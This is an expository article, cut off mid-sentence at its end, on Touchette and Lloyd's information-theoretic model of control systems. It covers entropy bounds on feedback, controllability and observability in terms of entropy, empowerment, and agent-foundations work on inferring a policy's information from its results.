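# Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 information-theoretic framework for control systems

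## Controllers as communication channels

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a furnace, an aircraft or a population of rabbits, toward a desired behaviour. A controller usually combines sensors, which measure the system, with actuators, which change it. Engineers have long described this arrangement in terms of information, but mostly without quantifying it. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd modelled measurement and action as two communication channels of the kind Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. They then used Shannon's entropy to calculate how much uncertainty about a system a controller can remove.

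### The signalman's three bits

In his MIT master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000), Touchette imagined a railway signalman who sets a junction where several incoming tracks meet one outgoing track. The junction connects only one incoming track at a time, and a train that arrives on any other track crashes. With two incoming tracks, the signalman needs one bit of information per train, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With eight tracks, he needs three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can single out one of 2 × 2 × 2 tracks. With one track, he needs no information.

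Three bits is the right figure if trains are equally likely on all eight tracks. Shannon's entropy covers the general case. For a random variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If a train is equally likely to arrive on any of eight tracks, the entropy H(X) is 3 bits. It falls to about 2.4 bits if one track carries half the traffic and the other seven share the rest equally, and to zero if every train arrives on the same track. Shannon proved that no unambiguous binary code can use fewer bits per message, on average, than the entropy of the source. A dispatcher who telegraphs the track number to the signalman therefore needs at least about 2.4 bits per train, on average, in the uneven case. Entropy also measures uncertainty, since it is largest when all the alternatives are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

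Now suppose the telegraph reports only whether the train is on tracks 1 to 4 or on tracks 5 to 8, with all eight equally likely. Call the report C. Four tracks remain possible, so 2 bits of uncertainty are left, written H(X|C), and the report has supplied 1 bit. The difference is the mutual information:

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

It is zero exactly when X and C are statistically independent.

Touchette also described a junction that needs no signalman because two tracks merge into one, so every train leaves on the same line. This is open-loop control, in which the action does not depend on the state of the system. In closed-loop control, or feedback, the action depends on a measurement of the state. An open-loop controller can still use general facts about the system. If nine trains in ten use track 3, a signalman with no telegraph does best to leave the junction set to track 3, and one train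 in ten crashes. A later exposition, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, calls the two strategies "blind" and "sighted" and compares them to earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs muffle sound without measuring it, whereas the headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse.

### From Wiener to the 2004 paper

Norbert Wiener used the example of a signalman in *Cybernetics* (1948), before Touchette's thesis did. Touchette's signalman needs information about the train, but Wiener was concerned with how a signalman checks his own equipment. Because switches can freeze and snow can bend the signal arms, every switch and signal has a "telltale" in the tower that reports what it has actually done. Wiener called this loop a chain of feedback. In Touchette's judgement, Wiener did surprisingly little to turn the idea into a quantitative account of information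 in control.

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by observing its molecules and acting on them one by one, in apparent breach of the second law of thermodynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* traces the idea to a letter James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1867. Leo Szilard argued in 1929 that each bit the demon gathers can lower the entropy of the gas by at most one bit. Touchette and Lloyd's main theorem extends this limit to controllers in general. Each bit that a feedback controller gathers allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the best that open-loop control can achieve.

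Touchette and Lloyd had a few predecessors in control theory. H. L. Weidemann had studied entropy in a restricted class of linear systems, and R. P. Poplavskii had written two papers in the 1970s that covered sensors but not actuators. A 1996 paper by Lloyd and J.-J. Slotine supplied much of the framework's conceptual basis.

Touchette and Lloyd first set out the theory, with its model and bound, in a short letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Physical Review Letters published it on 7 February 2000, according to MIT News' *MIT researcher proposes ways to control chaotic systems*. Touchette's thesis is dated February 2000 as well. Touchette and Lloyd's long paper, *Information-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Control Systems*, went through arXiv versions in 2001 and 2003 before Physica A published it in 2004.

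The letter contained the bound, a one-bit example and a calculation for a chaotic system. The long paper adds definitions of controllability and observability in terms of entropy, and a criterion for when a controller makes the best possible use of its information. It also covers proportional controllers, whose correction is proportional to the measured error, and reports simulations of a chaotic system with imprecise or noisy sensors. The letter proves the bound by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. The long paper gives a new proof that needs only the rules of probability and gives some indication of when a controller reaches the bound. Some of this material, including the controllability results, the new proof and the simulations with an imprecise sensor, first appeared in the thesis.

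### The two channels

The model follows a system through one control step. X is the state before the step, X' the state after it, and C the state of the controller, which selects the action. For closed-loop control, Touchette and Lloyd write the joint probability of the three as

p(x, x', c) = p(x) p(c|x) p(x'|x, c).

The factor p(x) describes the initial uncertainty, such as how often trains arrive on each track. The factor p(c|x) is the sensor channel, which gives the probability that the controller ends up in state c when the system is in state x. A perfect telegraph puts probability 1 on the correct track, and a faulty one spreads some of the probability over the others. The last factor, p(x'|x, c), is the actuation channel, which gives the probability of each final state given the initial state and action. Shannon represented a communication channel the same way, by the probability of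 each output for each input.

For open-loop control the joint probability becomes

p(x, x', c) = p(x) p(c) p(x'|x, c).

Only the middle factor has changed. The distribution of actions no longer depends on x, so I(X;C) = 0, which Touchette and Lloyd take as the definition of open-loop control. Even a controller with a sensor therefore counts as open-loop if the sensor's readings are pure noise. The comparison between the two strategies is fair because the actuation channel is the same in both formulas, so both have the same actions available and differ only in how they select among them.

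The model deliberately covers only a single step and has no memory, so the final state depends on the current x and c but not on anything earlier. All the sets of states are finite, although Touchette and Lloyd extend the results to continuous states by dividing the range of values into small cells. The model also merges the sensor and the actuator into one device, which assumes a noiseless connection between them, so p(c|x) includes all measurement error. The restriction to one step is less limiting than it might seem because, as Touchette points out, a limit on what one step can achieve implies a limit for any number of steps. The lack of memory is harder to address. Touchette and Lloyd compare their model to the memoryless channel of communication theory and leave controllers that learn or adapt to future work.

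Low entropy is also a weaker goal than good control. A junction that crashed every train would have a perfectly predictable outcome, with zero entropy. In their letter, Touchette and Lloyd claim only that the ability to limit entropy is a prerequisite for control.

### What an action does to entropy

Once c is fixed, the actuation channel becomes an ordinary channel from X to X'. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish three kinds of action by their effect on the entropy reduction, ΔH = H(X) − H(X'), which is positive when the action leaves the state less uncertain.

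A one-to-one action rearranges the states without merging any of them. If the state X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the action adds 1 and sends 3 back to 0, the entropy stays at 2 bits. A many-to-one action sends several states to the same state. For the same X, sending 0 and 1 to 0, and 2 and 3 to 1, reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1 without any measurement. A one-to-many action has a random result, because the actuator is imprecise or the system is disturbed by something that the controller cannot influence. If X is certain to be 0 and the action leaves it at 0 or moves it to 1 with equal probability, the entropy rises from zero to 1 bit.

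Touchette and Lloyd describe the effects of merging and of randomness as "typical", and neither effect always occurs. Merging two states doesn't change the entropy if one of them never occurs, and a random action can lower entropy. For example, if an action sets a fair bit to 0 with probability 0.9 and to 1 with probability 0.1, regardless of its previous value, the entropy drops from 1 bit to about 0.47 because the action erases more uncertainty than it introduces.

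Random actions are awkward to reason about, and Touchette and Lloyd deal with them by moving the randomness into a separate noise variable Z. They write the actuation channel as

p(x'|x, c) = Σ p(z) p(x'|x, c, z), summed over z,

where every p(x'|x, c, z) is either 0 or 1. For each value of z the final state follows with certainty from x and c, and chance enters only in the choice of z. Consider an actuator that should flip a bit but jams one time in ten. Let Z be 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. When Z = 0 the channel is "flip", and when Z = 1 it is "keep". Both channels are deterministic, and the mixture looks noisy only to someone who does not know Z. The controller can neither read Z nor set it, and Z is independent of both X and C. It need not correspond to any physical object. The same construction works for a noisy sensor.

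In an example from the thesis, Z is a fair coin that decides whether a bit flips, in addition to whatever the controller does to it. The final state is an exact function of x, c and z, yet H(X') is 1 bit under every strategy, with or without a sensor. In the theory of controllability, the entropy of Z is an upper bound on "control loss", the uncertainty about X' that remains when x and c are both known.

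### Feedback as a collection of open-loop controllers

Open-loop control is easy to take apart. Each action c turns the initial distribution p(x) into some final distribution, and the overall result is the average over actions:

p(x') = Σ p(c) [Σ p(x'|x, c) p(x)],

with the inner sum over x and the outer sum over c. Feedback seems to resist this treatment, because the action depends on the state and nobody can fix c at will. Bayes' rule gets around the difficulty. It turns the sensor channel around and gives the probability of each initial state once the controller's state is known:

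p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c).

With this substitution the closed-loop result becomes

p(x') = Σ p(c) [Σ p(x'|x, c) p(x|c)].

The closed-loop formula differs from the open-loop one only in replacing p(x) with p(x|c). A feedback controller is thus equivalent to a set of open-loop controllers, one for each c, each acting on the narrower distribution that remains after the measurement. Touchette and Lloyd call this conditional analysis ("separation analysis" in the thesis) and base their new proof of the closed-loop bound on it. The entropy reduction under a particular action changes in the same way, from H(X) − H(X'|c) in open loop to H(X|c) − H(X'|c) in closed loop.

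If the signalman's crude telegraph is always correct, the report "tracks 1 to 4" makes p(x|c) equal to 1/4 for each of those tracks and zero for the rest, and the signalman acts as if the junction had only four tracks. Each of the eight tracks produces only one of the two possible reports. If the report is wrong one time in ten, "tracks 1 to 4" leaves a probability of 0.225 on each of those tracks and 0.025 on each of the others, so a train on track 6 may meet either response. Touchette and Lloyd call this kind of control "mixing", and it is a main reason why real controllers waste information.

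### Keeping or flipping a bit

The example Touchette and Lloyd use most often has a one-bit system and a controller with two actions: c = 0 leaves the bit unchanged, and c = 1 flips it. Computer scientists call this operation the controlled-NOT gate. Both actions are one-to-one, so neither can lower entropy by itself.

Let the bit X be 1 with probability 0.1, which gives H(X) ≈ 0.47 bits. An open-loop controller that always keeps the bit changes nothing. One that always flips it swaps the two probabilities and leaves the entropy at 0.47 bits. Choosing between the actions at random raises the entropy, and with equal odds the final state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. With these two actions, open-loop control cannot reduce the entropy, whatever the distribution of X.

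With a perfect sensor, C = X. The controller keeps the bit when c = 0 and flips it when c = 1, so the final state is always 0. Therefore H(X') = 0, and the controller has removed all H(X) bits. H(X) is 0.47 bits here, and would be 1 bit if X started as a fair coin.

Once c is known, the state is certain both before and after the action, so H(X|c) − H(X'|c) is zero and the action removes no entropy within each case. The overall reduction occurs because the measurement sorts the possibilities into separate cases and the actions bring those cases to the same final state. Measurement alone would not reduce the entropy, since a controller that read the bit perfectly and then always kept it would leave H(X') equal to H(X). Anyone who saw the reading would know the state, but for everyone else it would be as uncertain as before. Touchette makes this point against a claim he found common in the physics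 literature, that measuring a system is enough to reduce its entropy.

The entropy that leaves the system ends up in the controller. After the step the bit is always 0, while C still holds the bit's original value and so has entropy H(X). Something has to reset C before the controller can repeat the operation. Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer attributed the heat Maxwell's demon produces to this reset, since erasing one bit releases k_B T ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant.

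## Controllability and observability in terms of entropy

The controller that keeps or flips a bit can always set it to 0 because its actions can take the bit to either value without fail and its sensor shows exactly which value the bit has. Control theorists call the general forms of these properties controllability, the ability to steer a system from one state to another, and observability, the ability to work out the state from measurements. An earlier conference paper, *Information-Theoretic Interpretation of Stability and Observability*, treated certain linear systems as communication channels with memory and described such properties in terms of information. Touchette and Lloyd express both properties as conditions on entropy that also apply to nonlinear systems.

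### Perfect controllability

Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly controllable at a state x if, for every final state x', at least one action c leads from x to x' with certainty, so that p(x'|x, c) = 1. For example, a system with the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 whose actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3, wrapping around after 3, is perfectly controllable at every state. It would not be if "add 2" were missing, or if "add 2" sometimes added 3 instead. An action that leads from x to one final state with certainty cannot lead from x to another, so a perfectly controllable system needs at least as many actions as states.

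Their Theorem 1 puts this in terms of entropy. A system is perfectly controllable at x if and only if some distribution p(c|x) over the actions satisfies both

p(x'|x) = Σ p(x'|x, c) p(c|x) ≠ 0 for every x', and

H(X'|x, C) = Σ p(c|x) H(X'|x, c) = 0,

with both sums over c. The reachability condition, p(x'|x) ≠ 0, gives every final state some chance of occurring. The certainty condition, H(X'|x, C) = 0, means that the initial state and the action together leave no doubt about the outcome. Here p(c|x) does not describe a sensor. It is a trial distribution for testing the actuators, and it depends on x because the action that leads to a given x' may differ from one starting point to another.

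Perfect controllability implies both conditions because each x' then has an action that is certain to lead there. If the controller uses only these actions, each with positive probability, every final state has a positive probability and no action in use leaves any uncertainty. Conversely, suppose that both conditions hold. By reachability, for any x', at least one action in use leads to x' with positive probability. Because entropies are never negative, their average can be zero only if every action in use has a certain outcome. The action that can lead to x' therefore always does. Lloyd and Slotine first proposed this result in *Information Theoretic Tools for Stable Adaptation and Learning* (1996), but without a complete proof.

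Classical controllability allows any number of steps, so even a simple system can be controllable in the classical sense but not in one step. One example is a 1 kg mass on a line, pushed by a force that can change only once a second. The state of the mass consists of its position and velocity. If it starts at rest, a force of u newtons applied for one second moves it u/2 metres and leaves it travelling at u metres per second, so no single push can bring it to rest 1 metre away. Two pushes can do so, with 1 newton forward for the first second and 1 newton backward for the next.

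Touchette extends the one-step results by letting C stand for a whole sequence of actions, so the two pushes count as one action. This works well for a system without noise. But if the first push has a random effect, a controller that measures the mass's state before the second push may be certain to reach a target that no sequence fixed in advance can guarantee.

### Control loss

When actions have random results, H(X'|x, C) measures how much of the outcome the controller leaves to chance. Touchette and Lloyd average this over the initial states and define the control loss as the smallest value that any choice of actions can achieve:

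L_C = min H(X'|X, C), with the minimum over all p(c|x).

The thesis defined the loss without the minimum, so the loss depended on how the controller chose its actions. With the minimum, it depends only on the actuation channel and the distribution of initial states. H(X'|X, C) is a weighted average over the actions, so it is smallest when the controller takes the action with the most predictable outcome for each initial state.

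The noise variable Z gives an upper limit on the loss. By construction, x, c and z together determine the final state, and Z is independent of X and C. Hence

H(X'|X, C) ≤ H(X', Z|X, C) = H(Z|X, C) + H(X'|X, C, Z) = H(Z) + 0.

Including another variable never lowers a joint entropy, so L_C ≤ H(Z), which is Theorem 2. Equality holds exactly when x, c and x' determine z.

Suppose that a disturbance flips a bit one time in ten, after the controller has kept or flipped it. Comparing the initial bit, the action and the final bit shows whether the disturbance flipped the bit, so the loss equals H(Z), about 0.47 bits. Now suppose that the disturbance instead flips the bit whenever a fair die lands on an even number. The die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, but the loss is only 1 bit, because the same comparison shows only whether the number was even.

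The loss is also the information that the noise and the final state share once x and c are known. Since H(X'|X, C, Z) = 0,

I(X';Z|X, C) = H(X'|X, C) − H(X'|X, C, Z) = H(X'|X, C),

and with the minimising choice of actions this equals L_C (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 writes the same quantity as I(X';X, C, Z) − I(X';X, C), which is how much more an observer would learn about the final state by knowing the noise as well as the initial state and the action. Touchette and Lloyd interpret it either as information that the noise injects into the system or as information about the system that leaks into its surroundings.

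Touchette and Lloyd compare control to error-correcting codes. In the simplest such code, the sender transmits every bit three times. If noise flips one copy, the receiver detects which copy disagrees with the other two, as a sensor would, and flips it back, as an actuator would. They argue that the control loss determines whether a given set of corrective actions is sufficient for a given type of error.

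### Zero loss without control

Touchette and Lloyd first define controllability over all initial states by two conditions, L_C = 0 and p(x'|x) ≠ 0 for every x'. After Theorem 4 they drop the second condition, reachability, and equate perfect controllability over all initial states with zero loss, I(X';Z|X, C) = 0. The thesis also treats zero loss as sufficient. Two small examples, which appear in neither the paper nor the thesis, show that zero loss is not sufficient.

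A controller whose only action leaves the state unchanged has L_C = 0 because the outcome is certain, yet it cannot move the system at all. The claim about error correction fails in the same way, since a receiver whose only action is to leave the three copies unchanged has zero loss but corrects no errors.

The other example has a one-bit system and two actions, "keep the bit" and "replace it with a fair coin toss". The loss is again zero, because the controller can always keep the bit. Both final values are also reachable, since the coin can land either way. Yet no action is certain to flip the bit, so the system is not perfectly controllable. Always keeping the bit satisfies the certainty condition but not reachability, while any use of the coin makes both values reachable but the outcome uncertain. Adding reachability as a separate requirement is therefore not enough, because the same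 p(c|x) must satisfy both conditions, as in Theorem 1.

### Bits of control and empowerment

Another quantity in the 2004 paper avoids this problem. If the action is the input to a channel and the final state is its output, the information that passes through is

I(X';C|x) = H(X'|x) − H(X'|x, C).

Touchette and Lloyd describe the conditional mutual information I(X';C|x) = H(X'|x) − H(X'|x,C) as the number of bits of accuracy with which the choice of action C specifies the final state X', given the initial state x. The condition that the action determine the final state with certainty concerns only the subtracted term, H(X'|x,C). The other term, H(X'|x), measures how widely the controller can vary the outcome.

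The value depends on how often the controller uses each action, so a fair measure of the actuators is the maximum over all p(c|x), which is the channel's capacity. With N possible final states, H(X'|x) is at most log₂ N, and it reaches that value only if all of them are equally likely. The capacity is therefore log₂ N exactly when a single p(c|x) satisfies both conditions of Theorem 1, which means that the system is perfectly controllable at x. For a single bit, log₂ N is 1:

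| Available actions | Control loss (bits) | Capacity (bits) | Perfectly controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 | No |
| Keep, or replace with a coin toss | 0 | 0.32 | No |
| Keep or flip | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Keep or flip, with a random flip one time in ten | 0.47 | 0.53 | No |

Researchers who study artificial agents call this capacity "empowerment". *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) defines it for a single step as the capacity from the action to the next state, given the current state x. It measures how much the agent could change the state, whatever it actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the term in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), and drew on Touchette and Lloyd's long paper for their model of how an agent perceives and acts. They wanted a general-purpose goal for an agent with no specific task, and proposed that, other things being equal, it should keep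 its options open.

Their version covers n steps rather than one. In one of their examples, an agent on an infinite square grid can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring cells, and it always perceives its own position. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits for one step and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits for two. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives about 5.9 bits.

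The empowerment channel also ends at the agent's own sensor, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's ends at the state of the system. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, the agent's five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.8 bits near the box, because the agent could vary the box's position as well as its own. If the agent could not perceive the box, the figure stayed at 5.9 bits everywhere. A companion paper, *Empowerment*, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

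Klyubin and colleagues' measure is open-loop because the agent commits to its n actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) replaces it with a closed-loop capacity to measure the power of a human working alongside a robot, since the human can observe the state while acting.

### Observability and sensor loss

Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly observable if the sensor never gives the same reading for two different states. Each reading then identifies a single state, which Theorem 5 expresses as H(X|C) = 0, where H(X|C) is the sensor loss, L_S. Like their definition of controllability, this definition covers a single step, whereas classical observability allows a series of measurements. For example, one position reading cannot determine the velocity of the moving mass, but two readings a second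 apart can if the force is known.

A noisy sensor can still preserve all the information about the state. Suppose a sensor reports the state 0 as "a" or "b" at random, and the state 1 as "d" or "e". The state doesn't fully determine the reading, but every reading identifies the state, so L_S = 0. The signalman's crude telegraph has no noise and always reports the correct group of four tracks, but it loses 2 bits because it doesn't identify the track within the group.

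The telegraph also shows that Theorem 2 has no direct counterpart for sensors. If Z is now the noise in the sensor, the telegraph has H(Z) = 0 but L_S = 2, so L_S can exceed H(Z). Touchette and Lloyd reach the same conclusion, but their example is a noisy sensor with zero loss, which is consistent with L_S ≤ H(Z). They do obtain a bound by reversing the channel. If Z_B is the noise variable that makes p(x|c) deterministic, the proof of Theorem 2 carries over and gives L_S ≤ H(Z_B).

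Theorem 6 states that if a system is perfectly observable, then I(X;Z|C) = 0. The reading C already determines the state X, so knowing the noise Z adds no information about it. Corollary 7 restates this as I(X;C, Z) = I(X;C). The converse is false. A sensor that always reads 0 has no noise, so I(X;Z|C) = 0, but its reading gives no information about the state, and all H(X) bits are lost. Observability differs from control here because x, c and z always determine the final state, whereas the reading and the sensor's noise need not determine the initial state.

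### Combining the two

Touchette and Lloyd call a system closed-loop controllable if it is perfectly controllable and perfectly observable. The controller can then read the system's state and choose an action that moves the system to any desired state, with a vanishing probability of error. For the bit, the controller flips the value if it differs from the target.

Perfect observability is sufficient for this but not always necessary. If the actions were "set the bit to 0" and "set the bit to 1", a controller with no sensor could reach either target. Measurement matters when the right action depends on the initial state.

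Continuous states need a further definition, because zero entropy does not mean certainty for a continuous variable. A variable spread evenly over an interval of length 1 has an entropy of zero, while a variable whose value is known exactly has an entropy of minus infinity. Touchette and Lloyd therefore apply the discrete definitions to cells of width Δ. They treat this as equivalent to requiring that, for every target, some action takes the system from x to within Δ of that target. The two requirements differ if the system stretches distances. For example, if X' = 2X + C, a controller that knows x exactly can place the state anywhere, but every action spreads a cell of width Δ over a width of 2Δ, so no action takes one whole cell into another.

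## How much entropy feedback can remove

A controller with perfect actuators and a perfect sensor can send a system to any target. Most real controllers fall short of that, so Touchette and Lloyd also ask how much uncertainty a given set of actions can remove, with and without measurement.

### Why entropy has to fall

A stable system stays close to a desired operating point even when small disturbances push it away. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to lower entropy, or keep it from rising, as necessary but not sufficient for stabilising a system. It is not sufficient because the system can reliably end in an undesired state, as at a junction where every train crashes, which also has zero entropy. If the final state X' always lies among k acceptable states, H(X') is at most log₂ k. For example, if a system starts in one of 16 equally likely states and must end in one of 2 acceptable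 ones, the controller must remove at least 3 of the initial 4 bits.

### One fixed action is enough in open loop

Suppose that an open-loop controller chooses its action at random. Touchette and Lloyd's Theorem 9 states that no such mixture removes more entropy than the best single action. The proof has two steps:

H(X') ≥ H(X'|C) ≥ min H(X'|c), with the minimum over c.

The first holds because knowing the action cannot increase the uncertainty about the outcome, on average. The second holds because an average cannot lie below its smallest member. Subtracting each side from H(X) gives

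ΔH ≤ max [H(X) − H(X'|c)], with the maximum over c,

and a controller that always takes the best action reaches this maximum. The 2000 letter stated the theorem without a proof.

Randomising the choice of action adds entropy equal to the gap in the first step, H(X') − H(X'|C), which is I(X';C). For the bit that is 1 with probability 0.1, tossing a fair coin to choose between keeping and flipping raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1. The extra 0.53 bits are the information that the final bit gives about which action the controller took. Randomising adds no entropy if all the actions lead to the same final distribution, as keeping and flipping do when the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

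### The closed-loop bound

Let M be the open-loop maximum, which is the largest value of H(X) − H(X'|c) over all actions and all initial distributions. Theorem 10, the main result of the 2004 paper, says that a feedback controller satisfies

ΔH ≤ M + I(X;C).

The quickest proof starts from an identity. By the definition of mutual information, H(X) = H(X|C) + I(X;C) and H(X') = H(X'|C) + I(X';C). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

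ΔH = [H(X|C) − H(X'|C)] + I(X;C) − I(X';C).

The bracket is the average, over the actions, of H(X|c) − H(X'|c). By conditional analysis, once c is fixed, a feedback controller behaves like an open-loop controller that applies c to the distribution p(x|c). M bounds the open-loop entropy reduction for every initial distribution, including p(x|c), so no term in the average can exceed M, and neither can the bracket. The last term, I(X';C), is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives the bound.

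Touchette and Lloyd present the same steps as a chain of inequalities. The identity keeps the terms that the inequalities discard, which helps to explain where information goes. If the controller reads a bit perfectly but never changes it, the final bit still matches the reading, so I(X;C) and I(X';C) both equal H(X) and cancel. If the controller flips every 1 instead, the final bit gives no information about the action, so I(X';C) = 0 and nothing cancels I(X;C).

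### When a controller reaches the bound

The identity shows that a controller reaches the bound exactly when every action it uses removes the full M bits from the distribution p(x|c) on which it acts and the final state is independent of the action (I(X';C) = 0).

Theorem 11 covers the case where every action removes the same amount of entropy, d, whether it acts on the whole initial distribution p(x) or on the narrower p(x|c). The best open-loop controller then removes d bits, and the feedback controller removes d + I(X;C) − I(X';C). Feedback therefore removes one extra bit for each bit of information the controller gathers if and only if I(X';C) = 0. Touchette and Lloyd call such a controller optimal. Keeping or flipping a bit satisfies the assumption with d = 0.

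A controller that is optimal in this sense may not reach the bound in Theorem 10, because d can be smaller than M. If the actions could also merge two states that have zero probability under p(x), M would be higher, but the controller could not benefit.

### The particle in a box

M has to cover all initial distributions, and an example in Touchette's thesis shows why. A particle is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells in a row, and a piston can sweep either half of the row. Sweeping the left half moves a particle there to cell 1, but a particle in the right half becomes equally likely to end up in any of the 16 cells. Sweeping the right half has the mirror-image effect, with cell 16 as the end point. A sensor reports only which half contains the particle, so it supplies 1 bit.

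With feedback, the piston always sweeps the correct half. The particle ends in cell 1 or cell 16 with equal probability, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to 1. Without the sensor, the controller's best strategy is to sweep the same half every time. If that is the left half, the particle ends in cell 1 with probability 17/32 and in each of the other cells with probability 1/32. The final entropy is about 2.83 bits, so the controller removes 1.17 bits. Feedback therefore removes 3 bits, which is more than the 2.17 bits obtained by adding the sensor's 1 bit to the reduction without it.

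Touchette asks whether this example is a counterexample and answers that it is not. If the particle is equally likely to start in any of the 8 cells in the left half, sweeping that half removes 3 bits without any measurement. M is therefore at least 3 bits, so the upper bound on what feedback can remove is at least 4 bits. In the identity, the bracketed term is 3 bits, the sensor adds 1 bit, and I(X';C) subtracts 1 bit because the final cell shows which way the piston moved.

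The discrepancy grows with the size of the box:

| Cells | Bits removed by feedback | Bits removed by the best fixed action, same start | Bits removed by a fixed action, half-box start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 16 | 3 | 1.17 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 9 | 4.01 | 9 |

With 1,024 cells, one bit of information lets the controller remove almost 5 bits more entropy than any fixed action could from the same initial distribution. A common summary of the theorem is that one bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. This is true only if "extra" means more than M, not more than open-loop control could remove from the same initial distribution.

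### What the letter left unspecified

The proof in the 2000 letter does not settle this point. There Touchette and Lloyd rely on the constant total entropy of the system, the controller and their environment. If B stands for the controller and the environment together, and B' for their state after the step, conservation of entropy gives

H(X) − H(X') = [H(B') − H(B)] − I(X';B') + I(X;B).

In open loop the last term is zero. Touchette and Lloyd define the open-loop maximum as the largest entropy reduction possible in that case, and add I(X;B) to obtain the limit for feedback. They do not say which initial distributions the maximum covers. If it covered only the actual initial distribution, the argument would fail for the particle in the box, because the terms other than I(X;B) come to 3 − 1 = 2 bits under feedback, but open-loop control from the same distribution can't get them above 1.17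 bits.

Touchette's thesis and the 2004 paper both take the maximum over all initial distributions. Their proof shows why, which the conservation argument does not. Feedback applies each action to p(x|c), and an action may remove far more entropy from that distribution than from p(x).

The same ambiguity returns in the 2004 paper's measure of efficiency,

η = [H(X')_open − H(X')_closed] / I(X;C).

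Touchette and Lloyd call a controller optimal if η = 1 and sub-optimal if η < 1. For the box with 16 cells, if both entropies refer to the uniform start, η = (2.83 − 1)/1 = 1.83. To guarantee η ≤ 1, H(X')_open must be H(X) − M, as Touchette's thesis defines it. But taking M as 3 bits then gives η = 0, even though the sensor lets the controller match its action to the half of the box where that action works. Neither version is a satisfactory measure of how well this controller uses its information.

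### Inferring information from results

Rearranged, the bound sets a minimum on what a controller must know:

I(X;C) ≥ ΔH − M.

This form interests researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. One question in the field is whether anything that reliably brings about a particular outcome must have information about its environment. John Wentworth has asked the related question of how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. The bound gives a partial answer. If a policy (a rule for choosing actions) removes more entropy than M, its actions must carry information about the initial state. An observer can conclude this from the initial and final distributions and the dynamics, without examining the controller's internals or observing its actions.

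In one example from *Proof Explained*, which Alfred Harwood and Alex Altair had posted online by April 2026, a computer picks a string of five bits at random and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the string changes to 00000; otherwise it stays the same. A fixed guess, such as 11111, can only merge that string with 00000. It removes the most entropy when those two strings are the only possible ones and are equally likely, so the maximum a fixed guess can remove, M, is 1 bit.

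Suppose a policy reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. It has removed 2.17 bits, so it must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. The policy Harwood and Altair have in mind actually has 4 bits. It observes the first four bits of the string and always guesses that the fifth is 1.

The identity accounts for the missing 2.83 bits. About 1.89 of them are I(X';C), because a string that remains after a wrong guess still reveals most of what the policy observed. The other 0.94 are missing because the policy's guesses remove an average of only about 0.06 bits within each case, far less than M.

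Harwood and Altair suggest two ways to get a better estimate. One is to replace H(X') with H(X'|C), which raises the minimum to about 3.06 bits. But this requires a record of the policy's actions, and anyone with that record could probably calculate I(X;C) directly. The other is to test the policy on a different initial distribution. If all the strings end in 1, the policy always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so it must have at least 3 bits of information.

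The inference is tighter when a wrong guess does more damage. If a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000, then M = 0, and the same policy, tested on strings that end in 1, must have at least 4 bits of information, which is exactly what it has. This variant shows again why M cannot be calculated for the same starting distribution. On those strings even the best fixed guess adds about 0.95 bits of entropy, so a bound based on it would allow the policy to remove only 3.05 bits, but the policy removes 4.

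The inference works in only one direction. A player who sees the whole string and enters its exact opposite has 5 bits of information but never changes anything. The bound also concerns information about the state, whereas choosing a good action depends on the dynamics as well. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, study how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. For an environment drawn at random, with n states and m actions, the policy reveals n log₂ m bits, the number needed to specify its action in every state.

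### From low entropy to a goal

An agent usually wants a particular outcome rather than a predictable one, so Harwood and Altair ask whether a similar theorem holds for expected utility, the average of the scores given to outcomes. Copying the form of Theorem 10 does not work. A policy's expected gain in utility is an average over pairs of an initial state and an action, so it cannot exceed the gain from the best pair. An open-loop controller that starts in that state with certainty and takes that action achieves the same gain. If the open-loop maximum is taken over all initial distributions, no policy can beat it, and a large gain never implies that the policy uses information about the initial state. Entropy avoids this problem because it is not an average of fixed scores.

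A follow-up post of August 2026, by a fellow on a research programme that Harwood and Altair led, takes a different approach, starting from a case where the entropy bound is useless. It rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. The agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella on a rainy day or without one on a dry day. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.08. But an agent that always stays at home always fails, so the outcome has zero entropy and M is 1 bit. The bound therefore implies only that the successful agent has at least −0.08 bits of information about the weather.

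The post replaces entropy with the distance between the outcomes and a goal distribution q. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

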